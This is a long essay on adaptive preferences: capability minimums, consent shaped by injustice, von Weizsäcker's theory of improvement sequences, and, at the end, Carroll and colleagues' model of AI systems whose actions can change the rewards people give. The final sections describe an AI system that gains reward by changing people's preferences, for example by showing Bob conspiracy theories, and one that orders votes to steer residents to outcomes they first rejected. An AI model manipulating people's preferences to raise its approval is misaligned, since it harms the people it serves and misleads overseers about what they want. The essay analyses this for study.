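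A person's freedom is the set of all the lives she could reach by choosing differently. London and Heidari then set a minimum for each of Nussbaum's ten capabilities and pick out the lives that meet all the minimums at once. This is demanding because a single life has to meet every minimum. For example, if a shift worker needs at least 5 out of 10 for health and 5 for affiliation (the scores are invented), she must be able to reach a life that gives her both.

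| Way of living | Health | Affiliation |
|---|---|---|
| Long shifts at short notice | 7 | 3 |
| Few shifts and a low income | 4 | 8 |
| Long shifts with two weeks' notice | 6 | 5 |

With only the first two options, she can reach either minimum but not both. A rule requiring two weeks' notice gives her an acceptable life for the first time.

In the model, an AI system may act on a person only if it meets two conditions. If she had at least one life open to her that meets every minimum, the system must leave her at least one. For each of the lives she considers best by her own informed and considered values, it must also leave her one that is at least as good. A system provides a meaningful benefit if it improves her basic capabilities or her ability to pursue her own plans, which a speaker that plays music on command usually does not do.

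The city's evening fares show how these conditions handle adaptation. In the first year, the condition about people's own plans would have ruled out the higher fare for a resident whose best life included the choir, unless she gained something that made up for it. By the fifth year she may no longer value evenings out, in which case the same condition would allow the system to abolish the evening buses. London and Heidari treat a person's values as fixed and leave changes in them to later work. In their model, only the minimums protect someone whose considered values have adapted. Those minimums protect her evenings only if whoever sets them thinks evenings matter.

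London and Heidari would allow a system to override a competent adult only if it knows what she would choose by her own values, she is unaware of some important fact, there is no way to tell her, and the burden on her is proportionate. Their example is pulling a distracted friend off the wrong train. A city that can write to its residents will rarely meet these conditions when it sets a fare, because it can usually tell them what they don't know.

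The model does not supply a number to maximise. People's goals have several dimensions, and the model does not require that anyone be able to rank every life against every other. London and Heidari say that they do not intend it for automated use, and they leave open whose interests should come first. Designers would have to add a score of their own. If the score were the number of residents who meet every minimum, the system would do best by first helping people just below the minimums, because they need the least help, and leaving those in the deepest poverty until last.

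Opportunities are also harder to measure than outcomes. Two residents may work sixty hours a week, one because she loves her job and the other because she can't pay the rent otherwise. A system that tried to reduce working hours would interfere with the first to help the second. To tell them apart, the city could offer shorter hours at the same income and see who accepts. It could also ask them, but then it would be relying on stated preferences again, and the second worker may have stopped imagining any other life.

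Someone also has to set the minimums. London and Heidari lower them for people with disabilities so profound that they could not reach the usual level. Barnes's warning applies here, because an official might blame a resident's body for a limit caused by a bus without a ramp. The model does at least include social conditions, and London and Heidari say that whether to change those conditions, the person or her resources is always an ethical question.

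A charter could have residents set the minimums through public discussion, as Sen would prefer, and forbid the system to change them. The system would then look for affordable ways to meet them. Khader's approach suggests giving the district that never had evening buses a trial service before the discussion starts, so that people there can judge from experience whether the minimums should include it.

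## Whether consent based on adapted preferences still counts

A preference can be poor evidence of what is good for someone and still lead her to consent to something. Consent makes it permissible to do what would otherwise wrong her. For example, a neighbour who takes her bicycle steals it unless she gave it to him. Her consent loses this effect if he threatened her, but it is harder to say whether it does when her preferences have adapted. Nobody threatened the residents who lost interest in evening buses, but the fares changed what they want, and their consent is now based on those changed preferences.

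### Mill and the Mormon wives

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill opposed calls in Britain to forcibly end polygamy among the Mormons, who had settled in a remote American desert. He strongly disapproved of polygamy, which he thought chained the women and freed the men from equal obligations towards them. One of his reasons for opposing intervention was that the women entered these marriages as voluntarily as women entered any other kind. He added that the sufferers had not asked outsiders for help, and he insisted that anyone dissatisfied must be free to leave.

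Mill also explained that women agreed because custom taught them that marriage was the one thing they needed, so many preferred sharing a husband to having none. Enoch complains that Mill nevertheless treats their consent as decisive, without examining the conditions that shaped it. He argues that oppressed people sometimes consent to their oppression, and that their consent can be a sign of how deep the oppression goes. He doesn't object to Mill's conclusion, however, since he finds it very hard to say whether a state should intervene in such cases.

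Mill's other safeguards don't solve this problem. Freedom to leave protects a wife who wants to leave, and outside help protects one who asks for it. If custom has shaped her wishes thoroughly enough, she won't want to leave or ask for help. The residents of the invented city are free to campaign against the charter, but that freedom is of little use to people who have stopped minding what the system took away.

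Enoch also considers a kinder reading of Mill, on which becoming a third wife might be the best option a woman in that community had. Enoch's comparison test depends on what she would choose if better options were open, and by that test she may not have adapted at all. Her consent then counts, but only as agreement to this marriage over staying single among the Mormons. She has not agreed to having so few options. Taking the marriage away and offering her nothing better would be cruel, but it would also be wrong to cite her consent in defence of the customs that left her with that choice.

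### Influence that works only while hidden

Elster himself objects to adaptive preferences because they undermine autonomy, which is roughly a person's control over her own life. Colburn agrees but points out that Elster never says what autonomy is. Elster treats it as whatever is left after we set aside the desires produced by faulty processes. But we need to know what autonomy is before we can tell which processes are faulty, so the explanation is circular.

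Colburn defines autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living in accordance with that decision. Deciding for oneself has two conditions:

- **Endorsement:** the person would judge her aims to be valuable if she reflected on them, even if she never has.
- **Independence:** her reflection is, or would be, free from influences that make the decision less her own.

Outside influences affect every decision, so Colburn has to say which ones are harmful. He argues that covert influences are, meaning those that explain a person's preference only as long as she doesn't know about them.

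He borrows an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp. A cinema flashes single-frame adverts for ice cream during a film, and at the interval people in the audience want ice cream. They believe they want it because it is delicious. If the manager tells them about the adverts, some may find good reasons of their own to have an ice cream, while others may reject the desire and feel it as an unwanted craving. In both cases, the person no longer has a preference that she accepts as her own and that the adverts fully explain.

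The fox is in the same position as the audience. He can't sincerely explain his preference by saying that the grapes are sour if he knows he believes this only because he can't reach them. The resident who took up painting when the fares rose knows why her tastes changed, so the change isn't covert. Colburn can therefore explain why character planning is compatible with autonomy and adaptation is not.

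Colburn's account suggests a practical check, which is to tell people how their preference arose and see whether they can still stand by it. But many everyday preferences might fail this check. The free-choice experiments suggest that people like an art print slightly more because they picked it, and hardly anyone would give that as a reason for liking it. If any covert influence were enough to invalidate consent, little ordinary consent would be valid. Colburn treats deciding for oneself as a matter of degree, so he can count a slight influence as a slight defect.

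Other troubling preferences pass the check. For example, a woman may know that a strict upbringing taught her to put her husband first and be grateful for that upbringing, so its influence does not depend on her being unaware of it.

### Enoch on injustice

Enoch distinguishes two values that people call autonomy: sovereignty, which is having the last word on a matter, and non-alienation, which is living by one's own deep commitments. The two usually go together, but they can conflict. If a friend hides the cigarettes of a smoker who is deeply committed to quitting, the smoker's life may fit her commitments better, but the friend has taken the last word from her. Similarly, a city rule might match a resident's principles perfectly and still infringe her sovereignty because the city imposed it without her consent.

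Enoch argues that consent matters because autonomy matters. People could hardly shape their own lives if their agreement made no difference to what others may do to them. So if an act of consent doesn't express the value of autonomy, the main reason to respect it is weaker.

Enoch's central example is a woman in a highly patriarchal society who goes hungry so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need. She prefers this arrangement and wholeheartedly approves of her preference. She has the last word on what she eats, so her sovereignty is intact. Yet Enoch thinks that her preference is not fully hers, and he tries to explain why.

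One explanation, based on the work of the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, is that people lack autonomy when they act on desires they would rather not have. This doesn't fit the hungry woman, who is glad to have her desires. Enoch thinks that her complete lack of inner conflict makes her situation worse.

Enoch gives two reasons to doubt another explanation, that her preference is too bad for her to be autonomous. A woman in an equal society might go hungry out of pure love, with nobody expecting it of her, and he sees no failure of autonomy there. People can also use unjust means to give someone better preferences, and he thinks those preferences would not be fully her own either.

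Enoch therefore looks to a preference's history. He proposes that a preference is less than fully autonomous if injustice towards the person who holds it shaped it in the appropriate way. The hungry woman wants what she does because her society routinely violates her rights. The fox's preference doesn't have this defect because nobody wronged him. It would if the grapes had been rightfully his and someone had put them out of his reach.

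Enoch includes the phrase "in the appropriate way" because injustice can cause a preference without making it any less the person's own. He imagines that someone kidnaps him and keeps him for years in a room with a piano and little else. He comes to love playing and still loves it after his release. He thinks this preference is his own, because the injustice of the kidnapping is incidental to his love of the piano. He admits he can't say exactly what makes a causal link appropriate. He also treats autonomy as a matter of degree, so a preference is less autonomous the more serious the injustice was and the larger the part it played in causing the preference.

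A person can later make such a preference her own by endorsing it. Enoch leaves the details open, but suggests that she may have to understand how injustice shaped her preference before she endorses it. Her motives for endorsing it also shouldn't be products of injustice. These conditions are more demanding than Bruckner's test of endorsement on reflection, which the hungry woman might pass easily.

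### Why defective consent doesn't justify interference

Enoch argues that even if the hungry woman's choice isn't autonomous, it doesn't follow that other people can overrule it. Normally, part of the reason to leave people alone is that their choices express their own commitments. He concludes that this reason is weaker in her case and may disappear, and he calls that conclusion dangerous. But even if the reason did disappear, that wouldn't by itself give anyone a reason to interfere.

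Anyone who wants to interfere still needs a good reason and an answer to the remaining objections. Interventions often fail or do harm. Outsiders also find it very hard to tell whether someone has adapted their preferences or is making the best of bad options, and trying to find out may be unacceptably intrusive. If officials questioned the woman about her marriage to learn whether her wishes were really hers, they might wrong her before they had decided whether to intervene.

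Another objection to overruling her is that it would violate her sovereignty by taking away the last word on her own life, whatever had shaped her wishes. Enoch doesn't settle how much weight this should have in his 2020 paper. He returned to the subject in *Autonomy as Non-alienation, Autonomy as Sovereignty, and Politics* (2022).

Whether consent based on an adapted preference has full force may depend on why the preference adapted. Enoch imagines that the would-be composer who became a philosopher gives away her musical instruments. If she gave up music because she lacked talent, the person who takes them is not a thief, even though her preference has adapted. But if she gave up because someone lied to her about her talent, her consent may not have full force. Enoch thinks this is true even if someone other than the liar takes the instruments.

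### Pettigrew's objections

Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, agrees with Enoch that what matters is how a preference formed, but he doubts that injustice in its history is enough to make it defective. He imagines a self-reliant gay man in a violently homophobic society who grudgingly joins a group of activists because he can't overcome the oppression alone. Over time, working with them becomes one of the things that give his life meaning, and he would now choose it even if he could succeed on his own. Oppression produced this preference, but Pettigrew hesitates to call the man's choices nonautonomous.

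Enoch could reply that the activist has made the preference his own, because he knows the obstacles he faces and values working with others anyway. This reply is reasonable, but the preference seems to be the activist's own even if he never thinks about where it came from.

In another of Pettigrew's examples, a society credits men with innate wisdom and never corrects boys. It gives girls plenty of freedom but criticises them when they are selfish or cruel. The girls grow up to have much better values than the boys. The society treats women unjustly by denying that they have the moral sense it credits to men, but Pettigrew is reluctant to say that their good values are not autonomous.

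The piano case may help Enoch here. The girls received a good upbringing for an insulting reason, and that reason may be as incidental to their values as the kidnapping was to the music. But Enoch can't say exactly when an injustice is incidental, so a critic could accuse him of deciding each case by whichever answer seems right.

Pettigrew also argues that Enoch's account may be circular. In one imagined society, the roles open to women involve caring for others, while those open to men reward pursuing their own interests. Women become somewhat more altruistic and men somewhat more self-centred, and everyone gets what they want. Whether this society is unjust depends partly on whether these preferences are the bad kind of adaptive preference, but on Enoch's account that depends on whether the society is unjust. Pettigrew worries that there may be no fact that settles either question.

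Enoch anticipates part of this circularity problem. He says that the injustice must be something other than the damage to autonomy it is supposed to explain. A law that bars women from engineering violates their rights whether or not they want to be engineers, so the explanation is not circular. The problem remains when the only objection to an arrangement is that it produces the preferences it then satisfies.

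The invented city's system comes close to this when it favours long weekends until residents care a great deal about them. It doesn't ban anyone from evening classes, and it may treat everyone equally. Using Enoch's account, we can't judge whether the residents' later approval is defective unless we have an independent reason to think the system wrongs them.

### Pettigrew's proposal

In September 2026, Pettigrew published his own answer in *Consent and the Formation of Preferences*, an essay on the blog of the American Philosophical Association. His longer paper of the same name is forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*. He argues that when unjust social pressure leads to a preference, whether that preference can support effective consent depends on how it formed. He compares three cases.

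In one example Pettigrew discusses, you admire an ornament at a friend's house and she offers it to you as a gift. She sincerely wants other people to have what they want, but she developed this preference to protect herself, because her family punished her whenever she sought something for her own enjoyment. Being selfless was safer than pretending to be, since someone who pretends might slip up. Pettigrew thinks it would be wrong to take the ornament, though less wrong than if she hadn't offered it.

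In another, a seriously ill patient consents to experimental surgery that might cure her or kill her. Without it, she will become unable to work. Her school, her parents, films and politicians have taught her that only productive lives are valuable. Pettigrew suggests that her consent isn't completely effective and that a surgeon who operates doesn't act well. *First among equals?* (2024) considers whether preferences based on social injustice should have the authority that doctors normally give to a patient's autonomous decisions.

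The remaining case is about Holt, who has never wanted children. Holt's society penalises childless people in many ways, and Holt's partner adds to the pressure. Holt agrees to have a child to avoid the penalties, still without wanting one. Raising the child changes how Holt sees parenthood. Holt comes to see pretend games, which once seemed dull, as a way to bond, and no longer thinks correcting the child is authoritarian, because it now seems to help the child discover who they want to be. Pettigrew thinks that if Holt later agrees to have a second child, this consent is fully effective.

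All three people faced unjust pressure, but it left them with different amounts of freedom to form their own preferences. The friend had little freedom to decide whether to be selfless, because her family punished the alternative. The patient had more freedom but lacked what she needed to use it, such as other ways of thinking about what makes a life valuable. Society forced Holt into close contact with a child but left Holt to decide what to make of it. Pettigrew emphasises attention and compares Holt to a character created by the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch. The character thinks her daughter-in-law undignified until she reflects more carefully and sees that the younger woman is spontaneous.

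This proposal deals well with the gay activist, who came to value collective work by doing it. But Holt's case may be less clear than Pettigrew suggests. Holt can't undo becoming a parent, and the studies of newly imposed bans suggest that people view what they are stuck with too favourably. A society that penalises childlessness may also be hard on parents who admit to regrets. Some of Holt's enthusiasm could therefore come from rationalisation or self-protection, and Holt might not be able to tell these apart from attention. The favourable verdict also covers only the second child and doesn't make the original pressure acceptable.

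### Workers who come to prefer short hours

Suppose that in the invented city's first year, the system cuts the working week of some warehouse staff from 38 hours to 24 and raises their household payments to cover part of the lost wages. Most want their old hours back. In the fifth year, the city lets them choose between a permanent contract for 24 hours and a return to 38 hours at full pay. Most choose 24 hours. The longer week is available again, so they aren't just making the best of bad options. Whether their consent fully counts depends on how they came to prefer the shorter week.

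Consider four of them:

- **Dora** works in a warehouse that was short of work, so the system cut everyone's hours equally and fairly. She found it painful to want hours she couldn't have. Without noticing the change, she came to believe that full-time work is for people with no imagination.
- **Emil** is an immigrant, and the system cut only immigrants' hours so that other staff could keep theirs. He spent his free afternoons looking after his daughter and discovered how much he liked it.
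- **Farah** lost hours in the same way as Emil. Her managers took shifts away from anyone who complained, and she gradually stopped wanting more hours, which kept her out of trouble.
- **Greta** lost hours because the system assigned short weeks only to mothers. Her school and every broadcaster in the city had taught her that mothers harm their children by working full time. She readily says that this is why she prefers short hours.

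| Worker | Colburn: hidden influence | Enoch: injustice | Pettigrew: room for agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | Consent is weaker | No objection | No unjust pressure to assess |
| Emil | No objection | Consent is weaker unless he has made the preference his own | No objection |
| Farah | Consent is probably weaker | Consent is weaker | Consent is weaker |
| Greta | No objection | Consent is weaker | Consent is weaker |

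The three tests give the same result for Farah, though it is unclear whether the influence on her has to stay hidden. She might recognise that she stopped wanting more hours to avoid trouble and still be content with her preference. The tests also give the same result for a worker whose hours were cut fairly and who deliberately took up fishing, since none of them gives a reason to doubt her consent.

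Colburn and Enoch disagree about Dora. She didn't decide for herself that short hours are better, so Colburn has grounds to call her preference less autonomous. But nobody wronged her, and she is like the would-be composer who gave away her instruments. Enoch's view seems more plausible as an account of consent, because people could rarely rely on one another's agreements if unnoticed sour grapes were enough to undermine them. Colburn's test is more useful for deciding whether Dora's signature shows what she would value on reflection.

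A test for hidden influence can miss cases like Greta's. She knows where her preference came from, but has never heard a serious case for the alternative. Colburn doesn't claim that covert influence is the only threat to independence, so he could still object to her one-sided education on other grounds.

The disagreement about Emil depends on what he knows. If he knows that the system discriminated against him and still endorses his afternoons at home, Enoch can say that he has made the preference his own. If nobody told him how the system assigned hours, he may meet Pettigrew's standard, which requires attention to the child, but not Enoch's, which may also require him to understand the injustice behind his preference. The city could help by telling workers how the system assigned their hours before asking them to sign.

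Even then, a worker could sign for a reason that these tests all miss. Suppose the system lists the 24-hour contract first and preselects it, and a worker who values time with his family signs without thinking. He has the last word, and the contract fits his commitments. *How nudging upsets autonomy* argues that such influence can leave both sovereignty and non-alienation intact but break the connection between them. The worker lives by his commitments because of the form's layout, not because he used his last word to do so.

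Farah's signature is the weakest of the four. The city can't use it to justify having cut her hours, because that injustice helped produce the preference behind her signature. But the defect in her consent doesn't entitle the system to put her back on 38 hours against her wishes either. On Enoch's view, a government should try to prevent the unjust conditions that shape such preferences. The city could start by stopping managers from punishing complaints. It could also let Farah try the longer hours for a month before she signs, and let her change her mind afterwards.

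## Measuring improvement when tastes change along the way

A worker who once wanted to work 38 hours a week and now wants 24 may validly consent to the shorter week, but her consent doesn't settle whether the change made her better off. It made her worse off by her old tastes and better off by her new ones, so anyone who measures welfare by preference satisfaction has to say which tastes count. The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, compares the difficulty to measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the length of the table. He thinks this is why economists have clung to the assumption that tastes never change.

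He avoids having to decide which tastes are right by asking whether a person could get from one situation to another through steps she considers improvements when she takes them.

### A technical meaning of "adaptive"

Von Weizsäcker describes a person's situation by the basket of goods she consumes. If the basket stays the same for long enough, her tastes settle, and she is then "used to" it. Write $y \succ_x x$ for "a person used to x prefers y to x". Her preferences are adaptive, in his sense, if for every pair of baskets

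$$y \succ_x x \;\Rightarrow\; y \succ_y x$$

and if the same holds for "likes at least as much as". In words, anyone who wants to switch from x to y will still prefer y once she is used to it. His example is a Berliner who would rather live in Paris. If her preferences are adaptive, she will still prefer Paris after she has moved there.

Elster calls preferences adaptive when a hidden process has fitted them to what is possible. Von Weizsäcker's definition of the term doesn't specify how tastes change or whether anyone notices, so it covers habits, acquired skills and the imitation of neighbours. It also includes tastes that never change, but excludes those of people who want something only until they are used to having it.

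In a 2012 lecture, *Democracy, the Market, and Human Behaviour*, von Weizsäcker supports the assumption with a well-known experiment. Researchers give coffee mugs to a random half of a class, then ask the owners what price they would accept for their mugs and the other students what they would pay for one. On average, the owners value the mugs substantially more.

The definition still allows a person used to x to prefer x to z while a person used to z prefers z to x. Residents with evening buses might want to keep them, and residents used to evenings at home might not want them back. A policy-maker who deferred to current tastes would leave both groups' bus service unchanged. Von Weizsäcker rejects that conclusion because he thinks welfare economics should be able to recommend reforms.

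### Improvement sequences

An improvement sequence is a finite list of baskets in which a person who is used to one basket prefers the next. In the simplest version of the theory, her tastes adapt fully to each basket before she moves to the next.

Suppose a city has two possible working-time rules. Rule A gives people long weekends and rule B gives them free evenings. Residents who are used to either rule always prefer the other. If the city asks every year whether to switch, residents say yes every year. After ten years they have approved ten improvements and are living under the rule they started with. Moving from A to B is an improvement sequence, and so is moving from B to A, so we can't use improvement sequences to decide which rule is better.

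These preferences are not adaptive, because people who want B stop preferring it once they have it. Von Weizsäcker gives the example of a man who sells his piano for €500, misses it so much that he now values a piano at more than €700, and buys a similar one for €700. If somebody then gives him €200, he is back where he began, although he welcomed every step. Von Weizsäcker argues that traders would exploit people with such tastes, and that learning and evolution would tend to eliminate the tastes.

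His first theorem states that if preferences are adaptive, no improvement sequence can return to its starting point. It requires three conditions:

- **Continuity:** a small enough change in the baskets or in a person's tastes never reverses a strict preference.
- **Non-satiation:** whatever her tastes, a person prefers a basket with more of every good.
- **Regularity:** an indifference curve joins baskets that a person likes equally. With two goods, if two sets of tastes give different curves through the same basket, those curves meet nowhere else. With more goods, there is a further requirement: if a person can improve from x to z by way of y, she can also do so by way of some weighted average of x and z.

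The theorem needs such conditions because adaptive preferences alone don't rule out circles. Von Weizsäcker gives a case with only three baskets:

| Used to | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| A | B, A, C |
| B | C, B, A |
| C | A, C, B |

People who are used to A prefer B, and they still prefer B to A once they have it. The same is true of moving from B to C and from C to A. These preferences are adaptive, but the improvements lead back to A. The theorem's conditions suit goods that people can have in any quantity. But if the city's system chooses among a few fixed packages of rules, residents could approve every change, both before and after it, and still end up where they started.

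### Why the theorems hold

The idea behind the first theorem is easiest to see with a measure of happiness. Let $U_a(b)$ be how happy basket b makes a person who is used to a, and suppose that a basket always makes her happiest when she is used to it. If she moves from x to y and then to z, and each step is an improvement,

$$U_x(x) < U_x(y) \le U_y(y) < U_y(z) \le U_z(z)$$

The strict inequalities hold because she prefers the next basket, and the others hold because getting used to a basket never makes her less happy with it. Her happiness therefore rises with every step, so she can't return to x.

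This version compares a person's happiness across different tastes, which many economists would refuse to do. The general proof avoids the comparison. With two goods, an improvement sequence that returned to its start would have to reverse direction somewhere, moving first towards more of one good and then towards more of the other. Von Weizsäcker shows that removing the basket at that point still leaves an improvement sequence. Repeating this eventually leaves a circle of two steps, from x to y and back, which adaptive preferences rule out. With more than two goods, he shows that an improvement sequence between two baskets can be replaced by one in a single plane, where the argument for two goods applies.

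The second theorem runs in the opposite direction. It assumes continuity, non-satiation and that no improvement sequence is circular. It also assumes that what a person ends up buying at given prices and income doesn't depend on the tastes she started with. It then follows that her preferences are adaptive, and that there is a fixed ranking V with the property that

$$V(y) > V(x) \iff \text{an improvement sequence leads from } x \text{ to } y$$

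V can be derived by imagining that prices and income stay constant while the person repeatedly buys what she likes best and gets used to it. Each change in her purchases is an improvement, because she could still have afforded the previous basket. Her purchases eventually settle down. If improvements never go in circles, these long-run purchases are consistent with one another, so by a standard theorem in economics, some fixed ranking could have produced them.

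Long-run purchases respond more strongly to prices than immediate ones do. In one of von Weizsäcker's examples with two goods, halving the relative price of one initially raises the ratio of its purchases to those of the other by about 41%. Once tastes have adapted, the ratio is twice its original level. If bus travel worked like this, a city that judged cheaper evening fares by the first month's passenger numbers would underestimate how much people would eventually use the buses.

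V records only which baskets a person could reach from which others by steps she would welcome. It looks like an ordinary ranking of what she wants, but she may never want things in that order.

### An approved route to a rejected place

**Second illustration.** Suppose the city chooses between three kinds of working week. Under x, people have ordinary shifts and free evenings. Under y, shifts are somewhat longer and most Fridays are free. Under z, shifts last until late in the evening and every weekend has four days. All residents have the same tastes, which depend on what they are used to:

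| Used to | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | y | x | z |
| y | z | y | x |
| z | z | y | x |

Residents who are accustomed to x vote for y. A year later, they still prefer y to x, but now they vote for z. Once they are accustomed to z, they prefer it to both x and y. These preferences are adaptive, and the improvements run only from x to y to z, so V ranks z first and x last. Yet if the city had offered a direct choice between x and z in the first year, every resident would have chosen x.

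A sequence of approved steps can therefore lead to an outcome that people would originally have rejected. Their approval after each step also adds less support than it seems to. If preferences are adaptive, people who wanted a change will prefer the result once they are used to it, so their later approval shows little more than that the change had no unpleasant surprises.

Von Weizsäcker treats agreement between the two judgments as a test of whether cost-benefit analysis still works when tastes change. He points out that the test is one-sided. Adaptive preferences make people approve afterwards of projects they wanted, but can also make them approve of projects they would have rejected. Stockholm's congestion charge is an example of the second case. Von Weizsäcker thinks markets have an advantage over majority voting in such cases, because a "preference entrepreneur" can launch a product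 that most people would have voted against but later buy in large quantities. He cites Steve Jobs's products at Apple as an example of anticipating such changes.

### Whether the original refusal condemns the route

We can't use V to answer this question. It ranks z above x only because a series of approved steps leads from x to z, so citing V to defend those steps only repeats that people approved them.

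Von Weizsäcker adds an Improvement Axiom to get from "people would approve each step" to "z is better". Under this axiom, people prefer an improvement sequence to staying where they are, even though they know their tastes will change, provided they don't expect to go in a circle. He considers this a weak assumption. The economist Christoph Vanberg disputes it in a 2014 comment, *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*. He accepts that people might agree to a path on which they learn to enjoy the piano. But adaptive preferences also include acquired tastes for tobacco or alcohol, and it is less plausible that people would agree in advance to the whole path that leads to those.

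Vanberg also notices that the axiom relies on preferences between whole sequences of baskets, whereas the rest of the theory uses only preferences between single baskets. The difference is crucial in the second illustration, where a resident who likes y may vote against it once she learns that it will probably lead to z, because she would rather keep her evenings than end up at z. The axiom assumes that she would accept the sequence anyway.

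In *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, von Weizsäcker (2005) deliberately compares a person's situation at each moment with the recent past rather than the future, because the past is settled and people can only partly anticipate changes in their tastes. This is a reasonable way to describe how people choose. It is weaker as a justification for the result, because it counts a person's approval of each step regardless of whether she would have approved of where the steps were leading.

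There is still a good argument for allowing such routes. If people could never be led to value anything their original tastes rejected, nobody could be taught to love difficult music. In his lecture, von Weizsäcker describes the later steps of an improvement path as learning how best to choose among new options. The residents may have been wrong to refuse z at first because they had never had a four-day weekend and had not yet learned how to choose. But they may also have understood something about the value of evenings that they later lost sight of. As with Stockholm's congestion charge, we can't tell which happened from the pattern of preferences alone.

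Von Weizsäcker doesn't think people always reach the best point available to them. When long-run purchases depend on initial tastes, a person may settle at one resting point even though another that V ranks higher costs no more. He suggests that advertising may be illegitimate if it keeps people at the worse point, and mentions cigarettes. This test could rule out a campaign that kept residents at x, but not the steps to z, because V ranks z highest.

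### From approved steps to imposed ones

Vanberg's most serious worry is that V could be used to justify coercion. If z is "truly" better than x, a government might conclude that people who refuse z are wrong about their own interests and impose it on them at once, much as a parent makes a child practise the piano. This would be awkward for von Weizsäcker, who wants to judge policies by people's own preferences and defends their freedom to choose.

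The economist Viktor Vanberg draws a distinction that helps explain the tension. On "utility individualism", we should judge policies by how well they serve people's true interests, and V might tell us what those are. On "choice individualism", people should be allowed to choose for themselves. This second view doesn't depend on whether x or z is truly better, so it needs no single correct ranking and holds whether or not preferences are adaptive. If von Weizsäcker's real concern is freedom of choice, he doesn't need his theorems to support it.

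Some of von Weizsäcker's other arguments do give priority to the act of choosing. He says that a free society that approves a project should also accept what citizens later do within their rights as their tastes change, even if it would have refused to go straight to the final result. He calls it "implicit paternalism" when a majority blocks a project it likes only because it dislikes where citizens would later take it. On this view, z is acceptable because people reached it through their own free decisions.

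This defence suits a society in which shops, employers and families gradually adjust to a new working week. It is less convincing in the city, where the system decides which options residents compare and when. The system could offer y against x, wait a year and offer z against y, without ever offering z against x. Residents would decide each vote, but the final outcome would depend on the order in which the system held them. An AI system that could predict how tastes will change could either warn residents where a sequence of votes would lead or choose the sequence for them.

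The original refusal therefore doesn't by itself make the route wrong, but it limits what the city can claim. The city can say that residents agreed to each change, but not that the people who lived under x chose z. It would have a stronger claim if it had told them in the first year that y would probably lead to z, and they had voted for y anyway. Such a warning would be uncertain, and von Weizsäcker thinks people are poor at forecasting their own preferences, but the city could at least describe what had happened in other towns.

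A right to go back would offer limited protection. Von Weizsäcker follows the philosopher Karl Popper in wanting free societies to proceed by small, reversible steps. Reversibility helps when a step turns out to be a mistake, but residents used to z don't want to go back, so they could keep the right forever without using it.

### Stability and legitimacy

Von Weizsäcker also argues, in *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability* (2014), that institutions can be stable and legitimate only if preferences are adaptive. His longer paper gives his reasoning. Lawmakers learn what people want by observing how they behave under existing laws. If people turned against whatever they had, that experience would be useless as a guide to new laws. People would also regret most reforms and become afraid to try any. He takes the success of free, democratic societies as proof that preferences are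 adaptive.

Vanberg doubts this proof. Much human behaviour is unpredictable, and institutions change constantly. The argument also depends on adaptive and anti-adaptive preferences being the only possibilities, but other theories of behaviour might explain the predictability we see. The success of democracies is therefore weak evidence for adaptive preferences, although the experiments with mugs and the research on habit give better support.

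Even if preferences are adaptive, the stability they produce is a poor sign of quality. Von Weizsäcker's example is health care, which Britain funds mainly from general government revenue, Germany from a levy on wages, and Switzerland from insurance premiums with subsidies for people on low incomes. He says that people in all three countries complain about their system but would vote by a large majority against adopting either of the others. He gives no survey figures, but if he is right, voters' loyalty can't show which system is best. He suspects that the three differ in quality and that two of the countries could improve theirs gradually, but that the first steps would cost too much to win support.

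The same difficulty affects legitimacy. Von Weizsäcker infers from the stability of institutions that they are legitimised, but stability shows at most that they are legitimate in Weber's sense, because people can also get used to arrangements imposed by force.

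## When the system that serves preferences also changes them

In von Weizsäcker's theory, people approve a series of changes one at a time, but nobody picks those changes for their effect on people's tastes. In the invented city, an AI system picks the changes and keeps whatever raises approval. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of this situation, in which the system's actions can change how a person evaluates things.

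### A model in which evaluations can change

Researchers usually describe the task of a system trained by reinforcement learning as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP specifies the states the world can be in, the actions the system can take, the probability that each action leads to each new state, and a reward function that scores every step. The system looks for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score. The reward function represents what a person wants, and it stays the same throughout.

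Carroll and colleagues let it change. Their dynamic-reward MDP has five parts:

- $S$, the possible states of the world, such as combinations of fares and shift rules
- $\Theta$, the person's possible "cognitive states", which include anything that affects her evaluations, such as tastes, beliefs and moods
- $A$, the actions open to the system
- $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$, the probability that an action leads to a particular new state of the world and a particular new cognitive state
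- $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, the score a person in cognitive state $\theta$ gives to a step

Because $\theta$ appears in $T$, raising the evening fare can change both what residents pay and how much they mind paying it. Residents can then rate the same fare low in the first year and high in the fifth.

This causes no difficulty if one policy is best by all the evaluations a person might come to have. Carroll and colleagues call a situation "normatively ambiguous" if there is no such policy. More exactly, let $EU_\theta(\pi)$ be the expected total score of a policy $\pi$ when the same evaluation $\theta$ scores every step:

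$$EU_\theta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[R_\theta(\text{step } 1) + R_\theta(\text{step } 2) + \dots + R_\theta(\text{step } H)\big]$$

In an ambiguous situation, no single policy maximises this total for every evaluation the person could reach. The horizon $H$ is the number of steps that count towards the total.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI system decides at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. If it does, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it does nothing, he has his original outlook at the next step. His scores depend on his outlook at the time:

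| Bob's outlook | System does nothing | System shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

Before the system influences him, Bob wants it never to show him this material, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist; afterwards, he wants it always to show him the material, even if he were to stop believing it. No policy scores best under both outlooks, so it is unclear which policy is right.

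Suppose the system adds up the scores Bob gives at the time of each step, which Carroll and colleagues call the real-time reward:

$$U_{RT} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

If Bob starts with his original outlook, doing nothing for $H$ steps yields $10H$. Showing him conspiracy theories at every step yields $-100$ on the first step and $100$ on each later step, for a total of $100H - 200$.

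| Number of steps | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
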